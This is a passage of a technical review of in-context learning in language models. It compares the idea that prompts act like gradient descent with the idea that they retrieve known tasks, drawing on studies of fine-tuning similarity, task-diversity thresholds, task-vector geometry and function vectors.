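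In the smaller model, in-context learning gave the right answer on 85.6% of the test examples that fine-tuning had corrected. A high percentage is unsurprising, because in-context learning was usually the more accurate method. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, it scored 92.7% and fine-tuning scored 73.9%. With that accuracy, in-context learning would be expected to get most of the corrected examples right, and it got 91.8% of them. Across the six datasets, it was about ten points more accurate on the corrected examples than overall, but fine-tuning may simply correct the easier examples.

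At each layer, they also compared the change in attention output caused by the demonstrations with the change caused by fine-tuning, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and random directions give about 0. The cosine averaged 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger. Both are well above chance, but 0.186 still corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees. In the smaller model, the attention weights on the query's own tokens during in-context learning had a cosine of 0.338 with the original model's attention weights and 0.442 with the fine-tuned model's.

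### Random networks and layer-by-layer updates

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the measure of attention output. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every output to the same length before computing the changes. If two outputs start from the same vector and move in unrelated random directions, rescaling shrinks both along the original vector, and this shared shrinkage registers as similarity. With random changes about 1.7 times as long as the original vector, the measure gives 0.25, higher than either average in the original study. Without the rescaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

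They also applied the measure to a network with random weights, which can't do in-context learning. The corrected similarity averaged about 0.09 over the five datasets in this test for both the pretrained and the random network. A network with trained word embeddings but otherwise mostly random weights averaged 0.12. A similarity of this size therefore can't be evidence that the network acquired a learning algorithm in pretraining.

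The result for attention weights is more mixed. A corrected measure, which compares changes instead of raw weights, favors the pretrained network, with an average of 0.22 against 0.15 for the random one. Most of that difference comes from a single dataset.

Fine-tuning also has a feature that a forward pass can't copy. Its update to an early layer depends on gradients that come back from later layers, whereas in a forward pass information only moves upward. Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a "layer-causal" version of gradient descent. It converts each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, computes the loss of that prediction, and updates only that layer. The averages over six datasets were:

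| Similarity to in-context learning | Ordinary gradient descent | Layer-causal gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, original measure | 0.187 | 0.279 |
| Attention output, corrected | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Attention weights, original measure | 0.435 | 0.283 |
| Attention weights, corrected | 0.267 | 0.336 |

The layer-causal version does better on both corrected measures, though the similarities are still low. It also makes larger updates than ordinary gradient descent, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that the size of the updates explains the improvement.

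These results are evidence against equating in-context learning with fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence against von Oswald's proposal of a small internal predictor. Deutch and colleagues point out that "gradient descent" refers to very different calculations in the two cases. The gradient of a linear predictor is a short sum, while that of a language model has to be computed through every layer.

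### Order and output in LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues base their main argument on the order effects described earlier, because reordering the examples must affect two equivalent algorithms in the same way. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can also depend on order if it takes the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues had already done. In-context learning was still more sensitive to order than these variants, and Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

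But they fine-tuned for up to 200 passes through the examples and took their first measurement after 20, and sensitivity to order declined as training went on. A forward pass processes the prompt only once, so a single pass of training would be a fairer comparison. Their experiment therefore probably exaggerates the difference.

The gradient-descent construction can also produce order effects. In most language models a token can't attend to later tokens, so the update to an early demonstration can't take later ones into account. Suppose the demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 5), which don't lie on a line through zero, and the step size is again 0.1. Two layers of unrestricted linear attention predict 5.40 for the query 3, as do two steps of gradient descent. If each demonstration can attend only to itself and earlier ones, the prediction becomes 5.70, or 5.64 if the demonstrations swap places.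 Sensitivity to order therefore rules out exact batch gradient descent, but not a slightly imperfect version of it.

A second test compared lists of the ten most probable next tokens. The lists from in-context learning and fine-tuning overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. The gap remained when Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, where earlier work suggested there might be a small internal predictor. However, the lists from models fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time also tended to overlap little. If two runs of gradient descent can differ this much, a difference between fine-tuning and in-context learning is weak evidence that in-context learning is something other than gradient descent.

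With a single demonstration, a different fine-tuning variant nearly matched the accuracy of in-context learning on each dataset. Adding a second demonstration typically raised accuracy more for in-context learning than for fine-tuning. Like the earlier comparison of 8 and 512 demonstrations, this fits task retrieval without ruling out a small internal predictor.

Their objection about sparsity seems weaker. At LLaMA's size, the construction of von Oswald and colleagues would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's matrices are far denser. But rotating the coordinates in which the model represents its tokens would fill in those zeros without changing the computation, so the density of LLaMA's matrices rules out the construction only in its original coordinates.

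### Context rewritten as a change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues drop the assumption of linear attention and still obtain an exact equivalence between a prompt and a change of weights. In a transformer layer, the attention output goes into a small feed-forward network, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix W.

Suppose that these quantities are single numbers. The attention output is 2 without the demonstrations and 3 with them, and W is 4. With the demonstrations, the product is 4 × 3 = 12. Without them, a weight of 6 gives the same result, since 6 × 2 = 12. The demonstrations have the same effect on the feed-forward network as adding 2 to the weight. For vectors, the smallest change that works is

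ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where a is the attention output without the demonstrations and a′ the output with them. In a real transformer, which also adds the attention output to the residual stream, a bias vector has to change as well. The team checked the full version on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

The equivalence is exact because it requires few assumptions. It holds for any prompt, even one that contains no task, and for a network with random weights. It also holds when other kinds of layer replace attention, as long as *a* isn't zero.

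Dherin and colleagues also show that the token-by-token weight changes have the form of gradient descent, but any series of changes can be written that way. If a weight moves from 4 to 6, for example, the loss −2w has gradient −2, so a gradient descent step of size 1 adds 2. This loss is defined from the change it is supposed to explain, and the next token gets a different loss.

The regression example shows how little this guarantees. Suppose the signs of the attention layer's values are reversed, so that the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) move the weight from 0 to −1 instead of 1. This is still an exact weight change and still a gradient step on a loss defined to match, yet the squared-error loss on the demonstrations rises from 10 to 22.5. To show that a model optimizes something, researchers have to choose the loss in advance and then check that the weight changes reduce it.

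Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient form follows algebraically from adding up changes. They also show that with linear attention and suitable weights, their update is exactly the least-squares step worked out above. In a transformer they trained on regression, the implicit changes pointed in similar directions to those from real fine-tuning and lowered the test loss in much the same way. This is good evidence about networks trained on regression, but it doesn't extend to language models.

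The weight change also depends on the query. If another query had attention outputs of 1 and 3, the equivalent weight would be 12 instead of 6, but a fitted predictor should be one function that works for every query. In a one-layer regression transformer, the team found that a single weight change fitted to many queries (up to 100) also worked well on new ones, so the demonstrations did have something like a common effect in that case.

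### The same examples in a prompt and in fine-tuning

Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, used a task simple enough to test on every possible input. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a straight line through the grid of pairs separates two classes, labeled "Baz" and "Rud". The main model was Llama3-8B. With the line at 30 degrees, the task is probably new to the model, though it combines familiar skills such as comparing numbers. The team gave the model the same examples in the same order, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, then tested it on all 10,000 inputs to map what it had learned.

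In Llama3-8B, in-context learning and fine-tuning learned at similar speeds and reached similar accuracy with up to 200 demonstrations per class, but they made different errors. After a few demonstrations, in-context learning tended to extend a demonstrated pair's label along its row or column. It also favored a boundary near 45 degrees, which separates pairs by which number is larger. The model's boundary was too steep when the true boundary was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60 degrees. Fine-tuned models also did better at 0, 45 and 90 degrees than at other angles, but their bias toward the diagonal was weaker. Qwen3-8B and two Gemma3 models showed similar row, column and diagonal patterns.

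The internal activations also differed. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned Llama3-8B had collapsed the inputs into two opposite clusters, one for each label. When the examples were in the prompt instead, the activations kept much more detail about the individual inputs. Fine-tuning that learned only a small low-rank change to the weights reduced the collapse, but the activations still looked more like those from full fine-tuning than those from in-context learning.

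Confavreux and colleagues conclude that their results match inference guided by priors from pretraining better than literal gradient descent. The biases support a role for pretraining but don't rule out fitting, because a small predictor that relied on features learned in pretraining, such as which number is larger, would also favor the diagonal.

Their experiment on order is harder to explain as fitting a predictor to the demonstrations. When the demonstrations alternated between the two classes, the model answered every query with the first class, even when the query repeated a demonstration labeled with the second. This happened in all ten randomly drawn sets of examples, while longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. A predictor fitted to the pairs of numbers would not get half of its training examples wrong. But a model that continues the alternating sequence of labels should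 answer with the first class, because a balanced alternating prompt always ends with the second.

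## From few training tasks to many: when a model stops retrieving and starts learning

The network that Xie and colleagues trained on five concepts failed on new ones, while regression transformers trained on a new function in every prompt did well on unseen functions. A network's ability to do unseen tasks may therefore depend on how many tasks it trained on. Linear regression is a good setting for testing this because researchers can calculate the best possible predictor for any set of training tasks and compare a trained network with it.

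### Two ideal predictors

Suppose a network has trained only on prompts from the functions y = x and y = −x, with noise of variance 1 added to each output. It then gets a prompt from y = 2x. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every input be 1 and every output exactly 2.

The best predictor for the training prompts gives the weights 1 and −1 a prior probability of one half each. An output of 2 is 1 away from what the weight 1 predicts and 3 away from what the weight −1 predicts, so each demonstration multiplies the odds on the weight 1 by e^((9 − 1)/2) = e⁴, or about 55. After n demonstrations, the posterior average of the two weights is

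(e^(4n) − 1)/(e^(4n) + 1) = tanh(2n)

which can never exceed 1.

Another predictor starts with a normal prior over all weights, with mean 0 and variance 1. Its posterior average is the ridge regression estimate

Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + 1) = 2n/(n + 1)

where the 1 in the denominator is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call predictors of these two kinds memorizing and generalizing.

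| Demonstrations | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 1.333 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.600 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 1.800 |
| 19 | 1.000 | 1.900 |
| 99 | 1.000 | 1.980 |

After one demonstration, the two estimates are almost the same, so a test with very short prompts could miss the difference. With more demonstrations, only the generalizing predictor's estimate keeps approaching 2.

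The memorizing predictor does better than ridge regression on the training tasks. If the outputs are all 1 instead of 2, its estimate reaches 0.96 after two demonstrations, while ridge regression gives only 0.67. A network that fully minimized its training error would therefore become the memorizing predictor, no matter how many tasks it trained on.

Gradient descent can also reach the ridge estimate. Take the squared-error loss on the demonstrations and add a penalty for large weights:

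L(w) = ½n(w − 2)² + ½w²

The gradient is (n + 1)w − 2n, which is zero only at w = 2n/(n + 1). With one demonstration and a step size of 0.25, gradient descent starting from 0 moves to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and converges to 1. It would converge to the same value from any other starting point.

The agreement holds for any number of weights. The penalized loss is the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to scale and a constant, so gradient descent converges to the posterior's peak. Because the posterior is normal, its peak is also its mean. For linear functions with normal noise and a normal prior, exact Bayesian inference, ridge regression and converged gradient descent therefore make the same prediction. In this example, the one-step construction also matches them if its step size is 1/(n + 1).

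So a network whose answers match ridge regression could be using any of these methods. Researchers still dispute which tasks its prior covers and how it computes the answer. Varying the number of training tasks tests how wide the prior is, but researchers have to examine the network's activations to learn how it computes its answer.

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on fixed sets of up to about a million linear functions, drawing each function's eight weights from a normal distribution. They trained their main eight-layer model on 128 million prompts, each with up to 16 noisy demonstrations. They tested the models on new functions drawn from the same distribution, so the test tasks were new but of the same kind as the training tasks.

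With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor. It was close to optimal on the training tasks but did poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved toward those of ridge regression, and its error on new tasks fell well below the memorizing predictor's.

To test whether the network had simply not trained long enough to memorize, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of prompts per task while keeping the set of tasks fixed. More training on the same tasks should favor memorizing. It did make the network less like ridge regression at 16,384 tasks, but it made the network more like ridge regression at 32,768, so they place the task-diversity threshold between these two numbers. For a smaller, four-layer model, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training for four times as long did not change it.

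With 32,768 training tasks, the transformer matched ridge regression on new tasks, while the memorizing predictor for the same number of tasks did much worse. The training functions therefore did not cover the space of possible functions well enough for memorization to explain the result. The transformer also outperformed a smoothed predictor that replaced each remembered function with a cloud of similar functions, even with the best cloud size. As the number of weights went from 8 to 32, the threshold rose only from about 2^14 to 2^16 tasks, although the number of functions needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of weights.

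Raventós and colleagues call this behavior non-Bayesian because the network departs from the best predictor for its training tasks and accepts a higher training loss. But Bayesian inference with a normal prior over all weights gives exactly ridge regression. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against strict retrieval from the training tasks but no evidence against retrieval with a prior that covers the whole class of tasks.

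*How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* proves that a small number of independent pretraining tasks is enough for a single layer of linear attention to come close to optimally tuned ridge regression. The model may generalize partly because a single linear layer has little capacity to memorize separate tasks.

### Why training moves between strategies

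If memorizing gives a lower training loss, why would a larger network learn anything else? Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a tradeoff between loss and complexity. A memorizing predictor for 1,000 functions has to store 1,000 sets of weights, while ridge regression is one short formula. They assume that training favors simple predictors at first and then accumulates evidence for whichever predictor fits the training data better. The log odds of memorizing over generalizing are

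γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss, and ΔK is its extra complexity. The team estimates this complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data, then adjusts it with a fitted exponent. The constants γ and α set how fast the evidence builds up.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. Later, the loss term can overtake it, and the network starts to memorize the training tasks and loses its ability to do new ones. Adding tasks delays this change because it makes memorizing more complex and reduces its advantage in loss. The change occurs when N reaches (ΔK/γΔL)^(1/(1−α)), so if α were 0.5, doubling ΔK/γΔL would make the network generalize for four times as long.

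Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, classification and estimating the mix of balls in an urn. They modeled each network's output as an average of the two predictors, weighted by these odds, and fitted three constants to checkpoints from 11 training runs in each setting. For linear regression, the average R² between this model and the networks' predictions was 0.97, where 1 means a perfect match. The comparison used only prompts from training tasks, so it doesn't show whether the formula also predicts the networks' answers on new tasks.

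The formula also gives a reason to doubt that the threshold is permanent. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly toward memorizing, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had reported for regression. The apparent threshold could be the point at which the shift to memorizing takes longer than the training run. The longer runs of the four-layer model showed no such drift, but under the formula the delay can be arbitrarily long when the two predictors give nearly the same answers, so finite experiments can't easily distinguish a very long delay from a permanent change.

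### Reading a posterior from task vectors

Outputs alone can't show how a network represents the task it has inferred. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) therefore examines the hidden states (the residual-stream vectors at each position) of small transformers. It uses three kinds of task: rolls of a biased six-sided die, linear regression with six weights, and Markov chains, in which each symbol's probabilities depend on the previous symbol.

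They first trained each network on three tasks. To get a task's vector, they averaged the hidden states at one layer over many long sequences from that task, then subtracted the average over all tasks. Function vectors, by contrast, come from the outputs of attention heads. The three task vectors are the corners of a triangle. If the network represents posterior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three tasks, its hidden state should lie at the average of the corners weighted by those probabilities, once the effects of position and the current token are removed.

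This description fitted the hidden states in a middle layer of the Markov-chain network with an R² of 0.90. The largest coefficient always belonged to the task with the highest posterior probability, and the coefficients predicted the exact posterior with an R² of 0.98. When random vectors of the same length replaced the corners, the R² for predicting the posterior was only 0.16. The description worked less well near the output, where the fit for the Markov chains fell to between 0.5 and 0.6.

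To test whether the network uses these coefficients, the team moved its hidden states to random points in the triangle and left everything else about them unchanged. The outputs shifted toward the corresponding mixture of tasks. In the Markov-chain network, the average KL divergence from the target mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Moving the state to the corner of the most likely task left a divergence of 0.09, and swapping two corners left 0.14. So the network blends the tasks in proportion to the coefficients rather than choosing one. For networks with three known tasks, this is direct evidence of task retrieval as an internal computation.

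Yan and colleagues also prove that two more transformer blocks, with suitable weights, could convert such a hidden state into the Bayesian prediction.

### A separate subspace for unseen tasks

A triangle lies in a two-dimensional plane, but a six-sided die has five probabilities that can vary independently, so the plane has too few dimensions to represent an arbitrary new die well. Yan and colleagues prove more generally that some hidden states must lie well outside the span of the task vectors if two conditions hold: accurate predictions for new tasks vary along many more dimensions than that span has, and small changes in the hidden state have only limited effects on the output.

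To see where the hidden states lie, they trained networks on a mixture of tasks. Three major tasks made up 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks shared the other 10%. With many minor tasks, the networks learned to predict new dice, chains and linear functions, and their hidden states on these new tasks became nearly perpendicular to the plane of the major task vectors.

That alone is weak evidence, because a random vector in a 128-dimensional space has, on average, only 1.6% of its squared length in any given plane. Yan and colleagues report that, in a comparison with random subspaces, the directions relevant to new tasks began inside the task-vector subspace and moved out of it during training.

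The interventions are more convincing. In one, the team suppressed the part of the hidden state that lies in the task-vector subspace. In the other, they suppressed a small set of directions perpendicular to it, chosen for their effect on held-out data from minor tasks. The table gives the damage as a percentage of the improvement that context normally brings. At 100%, context no longer helps, and above 100% the network does worse than it would without context.

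| | Task-vector subspace: major tasks | Task-vector subspace: unseen tasks | Perpendicular directions: major tasks | Perpendicular directions: unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% |
| Markov chains | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% |
| Linear regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% |

This is a double dissociation, in which each intervention mainly damages one kind of task and spares the other. Suppressing random perpendicular directions did only 2–3% damage. The separation is limited to the middle layers. In early and final layers, suppressing the perpendicular directions harmed both major and unseen tasks. The team also subtracted more than the whole component along these directions, which reverses the component instead of deleting it. If the multiplier were 2, for example, a component of 3 would become −3. The figures may therefore overstate the damage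 that deletion alone would cause.

The perpendicular directions encode statistics of the context. For a die, the natural statistic is how often each face has come up, which is all that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over dice needs. So the model need not use gradient descent to handle unseen tasks. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* describes a similar coexistence in a small transformer, which recalls a sequence by its label and makes Bayesian-style predictions from recent observations using separate mechanisms that emerge at different times in training.

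### Data per task or number of tasks?

Adding minor tasks to this mixture also leaves less data for each one. Yan and colleagues separated the two effects in the Markov-chain networks. They scored each network, with a negative score if it was closer to the memorizing predictor and a positive score if it was closer to the generalizing one. With 256 minor tasks sharing the usual 10% of the data, the score was 0.90. When they gave the minor tasks more of the data, so that each had the same share as in a mixture with 64 minor tasks, the score was −0.56. They conclude that the networks shift toward generalizing because each minor task has less data, not because there are more tasks.

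Another of their runs suggests this conclusion is too strong. With 1,024 minor tasks making up 80% of the data, the score was 1.75. Each task had the same share of the data as in a mixture where 128 minor tasks make up 10%, but the score for that mixture, interpolated from neighboring runs, is close to zero. So the number of minor tasks or their combined share of the data must also matter. The threshold experiment is also hard to explain by data per task alone, because above 32,768 tasks, more data per task made the network generalize better.

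The two studies also differ on the order of events. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on a moderate number of tasks generalized first and memorized later. In the mixtures with many minor tasks, Yan and colleagues found retrieval early in training and generalization later. The difference may come from the mixture, because when three tasks make up 90% of the data, training favors learning those three first.

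### Where task vectors fail

Dice, Markov chains and linear regression all have compact summaries. Once the task is known, the next prediction depends on at most the current token. Yan and colleagues built a counterexample from Dyck strings, which are balanced strings of brackets such as "(()())". Each task was one of the 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets, and they scattered that string's brackets, in order, among random symbols.

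A small transformer learned to predict these sequences almost optimally. At points where it had to match a bracket with a distant one, the task and the last three brackets together left nearly all of the variance in its hidden state unexplained. Conditioning on the number of open brackets left 58–84% unexplained, while conditioning on the whole string of brackets so far left only about 3%. The network represented prefixes differently even when they had the same number of open brackets, as "(()" and "()(" do.

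So a network can learn a set of known tasks without forming a stable vector for each one. This seems to happen only when there is no limit on how far back the dependence between symbols extends. In Markov chains where each symbol depended on up to ten earlier ones, the task vectors and the separate subspace both persisted.

### Word tasks and personas in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues then looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 word tasks, such as translating English to French or giving antonyms, and made artificial variants by changing the input or the answer. One variant repeated the input word ("run" became "runrun"), and others spelled the answer backward.

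After one demonstration, the coefficients identified the prompt's task among five candidates no better than chance in any model. After four, they were right at least 97% of the time, a rapid rise that task retrieval predicts. On the artificial variants, the hidden states stayed mostly outside the span of the 12 task vectors, except in Gemma-3-4B, where ordinary and artificial tasks were not clearly separated. Gemma-3-4B also had the highest median accuracy on the ordinary tasks, 80%, so good performance does not require clear separation.

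The result is weaker evidence about novel tasks than it might appear. A familiar task that was not among the 12 could also lie outside their span, and repeating a word or giving its first letter is hardly new to a language model. The coefficients also don't show that a model can do the task. After 20 demonstrations, the task could be identified perfectly from the coefficients in all 12 models, but median accuracy was 30% or lower in five of the models. Llama-3-8B's median was 8%, which is so low that the method of scoring the first token may be partly responsible. The team did not intervene on the pretrained models and describes this evidence as observational.

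Personas gave a more gradual result. Yan and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of first-person statements that fit one of three personas, characterized by psychopathy, an interest in science or agreeableness. With psychopathy statements, the coefficient on that persona rose as follows:

| Statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

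In a related test where the model answered yes-or-no questions, the coefficients had a correlation of 0.92 with the strength of its answers.

Yan and colleagues interpret the coefficients as the model's belief about the persona. In lists of 32 statements that mixed psychopathy with an interest in science, the coefficient rose almost in proportion to the share of psychopathy statements. A posterior over three distinct personas would change much more abruptly. If each statement favored its own persona by odds of only 1.5 to 1, 24 psychopathy statements and 8 science statements would give odds of more than 600 to 1 for psychopathy. The gradual rise looks more like a running average of the statements, or like inference about a persona that can itself be a mixture.

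### Functions outside the training class

The unseen dice, chains and linear functions all came from the classes used in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested models on functions from other classes. They trained separate GPT-2 models on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, with 20-dimensional inputs, and tested each model on all three classes.

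Each model's error approached zero on the class of functions it was trained on. On another class, its error approached that of a predictor from its training class fitted to the demonstrations by gradient descent. For example, a model trained on linear functions treated quadratic data as if it were linear. In one dimension, with inputs spread evenly around zero, the best line through zero for y = x² is flat, so more demonstrations can't help such a model past a certain point.

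This interpretation is more convincing because, when the models trained on linear or quadratic functions were tested on another class, their error peaked at exactly 20 demonstrations. With that many demonstrations, a linear predictor with 20 weights can fit every one exactly, including the parts that no linear function can really explain. More demonstrations then average out this error. Still, the match with gradient descent is only in the outputs, and ridge regression shows that matching outputs reveal little about the method.

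Wang and colleagues also trained a model on all three classes and tested it on four others, including cubic functions and networks with a different activation function. Its error was close to that of whichever single-class model did best on the test functions. For mixtures of linear tasks, they prove that the ideal predictor gives more weight to training tasks with low error on the demonstrations and with similar inputs. The model seems to retrieve a familiar class and then fit a member of it.

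In their experiments, adding more training tasks from the same class did not remove this limit. How far apart the tasks are may matter as well as how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* measures diversity by something other than the number of tasks, and reports that as diversity increases, transformers trained on linear functions shift from a solution that works only within the training distribution to a more general one.

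Pretrained language models have been trained on far more kinds of task, so it's harder to tell which tasks are new to them. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B prompts in which the right answer was the usual one spelled backward. In a list of countries and capitals, for example, the right answer for "Turkey" would be "araknA". The model was more likely to reverse the query itself, giving "yekruT", although it rarely gave either answer. The task combines familiar steps in a new way, and the model tended to skip one of them.

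They also used random linear maps to assign Llama-3-8B's word embeddings, the vectors that represent its input tokens, to ten labels. The model's accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, even with about 1,000 demonstrations. Accuracy was far higher when the prompt instead repeated the same ten pairs, so that the model could copy the answer. A GPT-2 model trained on such maps learned to do the task, so a transformer can learn it with the right training. But it is a severe test of learning from a prompt, because Llama-3-8B's embeddings have 4,096 components and 1,000 demonstrations are too few to determine a general linear map of that size. Even a good linear learner would probably make many mistakes.

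## Function vectors: one activation that carries the task

Yan and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on a few tasks can represent each task by an average hidden state. In 2023, two teams had reported something similar in pretrained language models. Each team recorded a vector while a model processed demonstrations of a task, then inserted it while the same model processed a prompt without demonstrations. The model often still performed the task. This looks like task retrieval, in which the vector points the model to something it has already learned, but a fitting procedure could also produce a compact vector.

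### Two ways to extract the vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, take their vector from the residual stream. Their prompts put an arrow between each input and its answer, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", and the model has to answer "Yellow" at the last arrow. Halfway through the layers, the hidden state at that arrow may already contain information about corn as well as the task. So they replace "Corn" with an unrelated word, such as "Plum", and record the hidden state at the last arrow. They then run the model on "Corn →" with no demonstrations and, at the same layer, replace the arrow's hidden state with the recorded one.

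The experiments covered 18 simple tasks, including translation, antonyms and capitals, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the same models reached only 10–20% without demonstrations or a vector.

In an ordinary prompt, the later layers can also attend to the demonstrations directly. To test whether the vector or the demonstrations matter more, Hendel and colleagues gave a model demonstrations of one task and inserted the vector of another. When the demonstrations turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

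Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, build their vector from attention heads instead. They first tried averaging the whole hidden state at the last token over many prompts. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, adding this average raised accuracy on prompts without demonstrations from 5.5% to only 9.5% across six tasks. They then looked for the heads that carry the task.

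For each head a and task t, let ā_t be the head's average output at the last token over intact prompts. The head's FV score, the measure from the patching test described earlier, is the average gain in the probability of the right answer when ā_t replaces the head's output on a corrupted prompt:

FV score(a) = average of [P(right answer | corrupted prompt, a := ā_t) − P(right answer | corrupted prompt)]

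where the average runs over prompts and tasks. If the replacement raises the probability of "Ankara" from 0.05 to 0.12, for example, that prompt contributes 0.07. The function vector (FV) for the task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads:

v_t = Σ ā_t, summed over the heads a in the set A

In GPT-J, the set A contains 10 of the 448 heads. The heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. Todd and colleagues add v_t to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The average accuracies on the six tasks were:

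| Model and prompt | Without the FV | With the FV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no demonstrations | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no demonstrations | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so the 57.5% means that the vector recovered somewhat more than half of what the demonstrations achieved.

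The vector also works in ordinary sentences. Adding GPT-J's antonym vector to its activations on the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" raised the share of completions containing the antonym of x from 0.3% to 67.7%.

### Removing the heads

Yin and Steinhardt tested whether models normally depend on these heads by running ablations in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an FV score and a token-induction score, then classed the top 2% of each model's heads by FV score as FV heads and the top 2% by token-induction score as induction heads. In the largest Pythia model, 2% is about 20 heads.

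In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, the FV heads had induction scores at around the 90th to 95th percentile, and the induction heads ranked about as high on FV score. Removing induction heads could therefore reduce accuracy because some of them also contribute to the FV. To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of FV heads, then removed FV heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads.

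With this control, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy only slightly more than removing random heads. Removing FV heads still caused a large drop, and the difference grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

The results were the opposite for the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing FV heads did, although the difference shrank with scale. This explains much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues' results.

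The comparison on few-shot accuracy is somewhat biased toward FV heads. A head's FV score measures how much it raises the probability of the right answer in few-shot prompts, whereas its induction score measures how much it attends to the right place in random text. Heads selected for their effect on few-shot answers unsurprisingly matter for few-shot accuracy. But Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to compute the scores, so the heads at least matter beyond the tasks used to identify them.

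FV heads also appear too late in training to explain how few-shot learning begins. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to rise when the induction heads emerged. Many FV heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps models develop the FV mechanism. They also consider that these heads might combine induction with something else, but that would not easily explain why removing FV heads with low induction scores hurts performance.

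### The case for task retrieval

Hendel's and Todd's vectors are good evidence that the knowledge needed for these tasks comes from the weights. A vector extracted from a few country-capital pairs also works for countries whose capitals weren't in the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues found that vectors from different demonstrations of the same task clustered together. When they decoded LLaMA 13B's country-capital vector as if it were a next-word prediction, the top ten tokens included "capital" and "cities".

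The vector also seems to need further processing before it produces an answer. Todd and colleagues found that its effect fell sharply when they added it in late layers, which suggests that it triggers nonlinear computations in those layers. The vector often encoded the range of possible answers, but a vector rebuilt from that information alone did not work as well. These results are consistent with the demonstrations selecting a known task and the later layers carrying it out, as are the posterior-weighted mixtures of task vectors in Yan's small transformers.

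The main weakness of this argument is the choice of tasks. Language models learn capitals, antonyms, translations and past tenses in pretraining, and Todd's main test left out any query that the model could not already answer. Such experiments can only find known tasks, so they can't show what a model does with a novel one. The nearest thing to a novel task in Todd's study is a combination of known parts. The team could, to some extent, add the vectors of simple tasks to get a vector for a more complex one. Retrieval could explain that too, if the model can retrieve several parts at once.

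### A vector that comes from fitting

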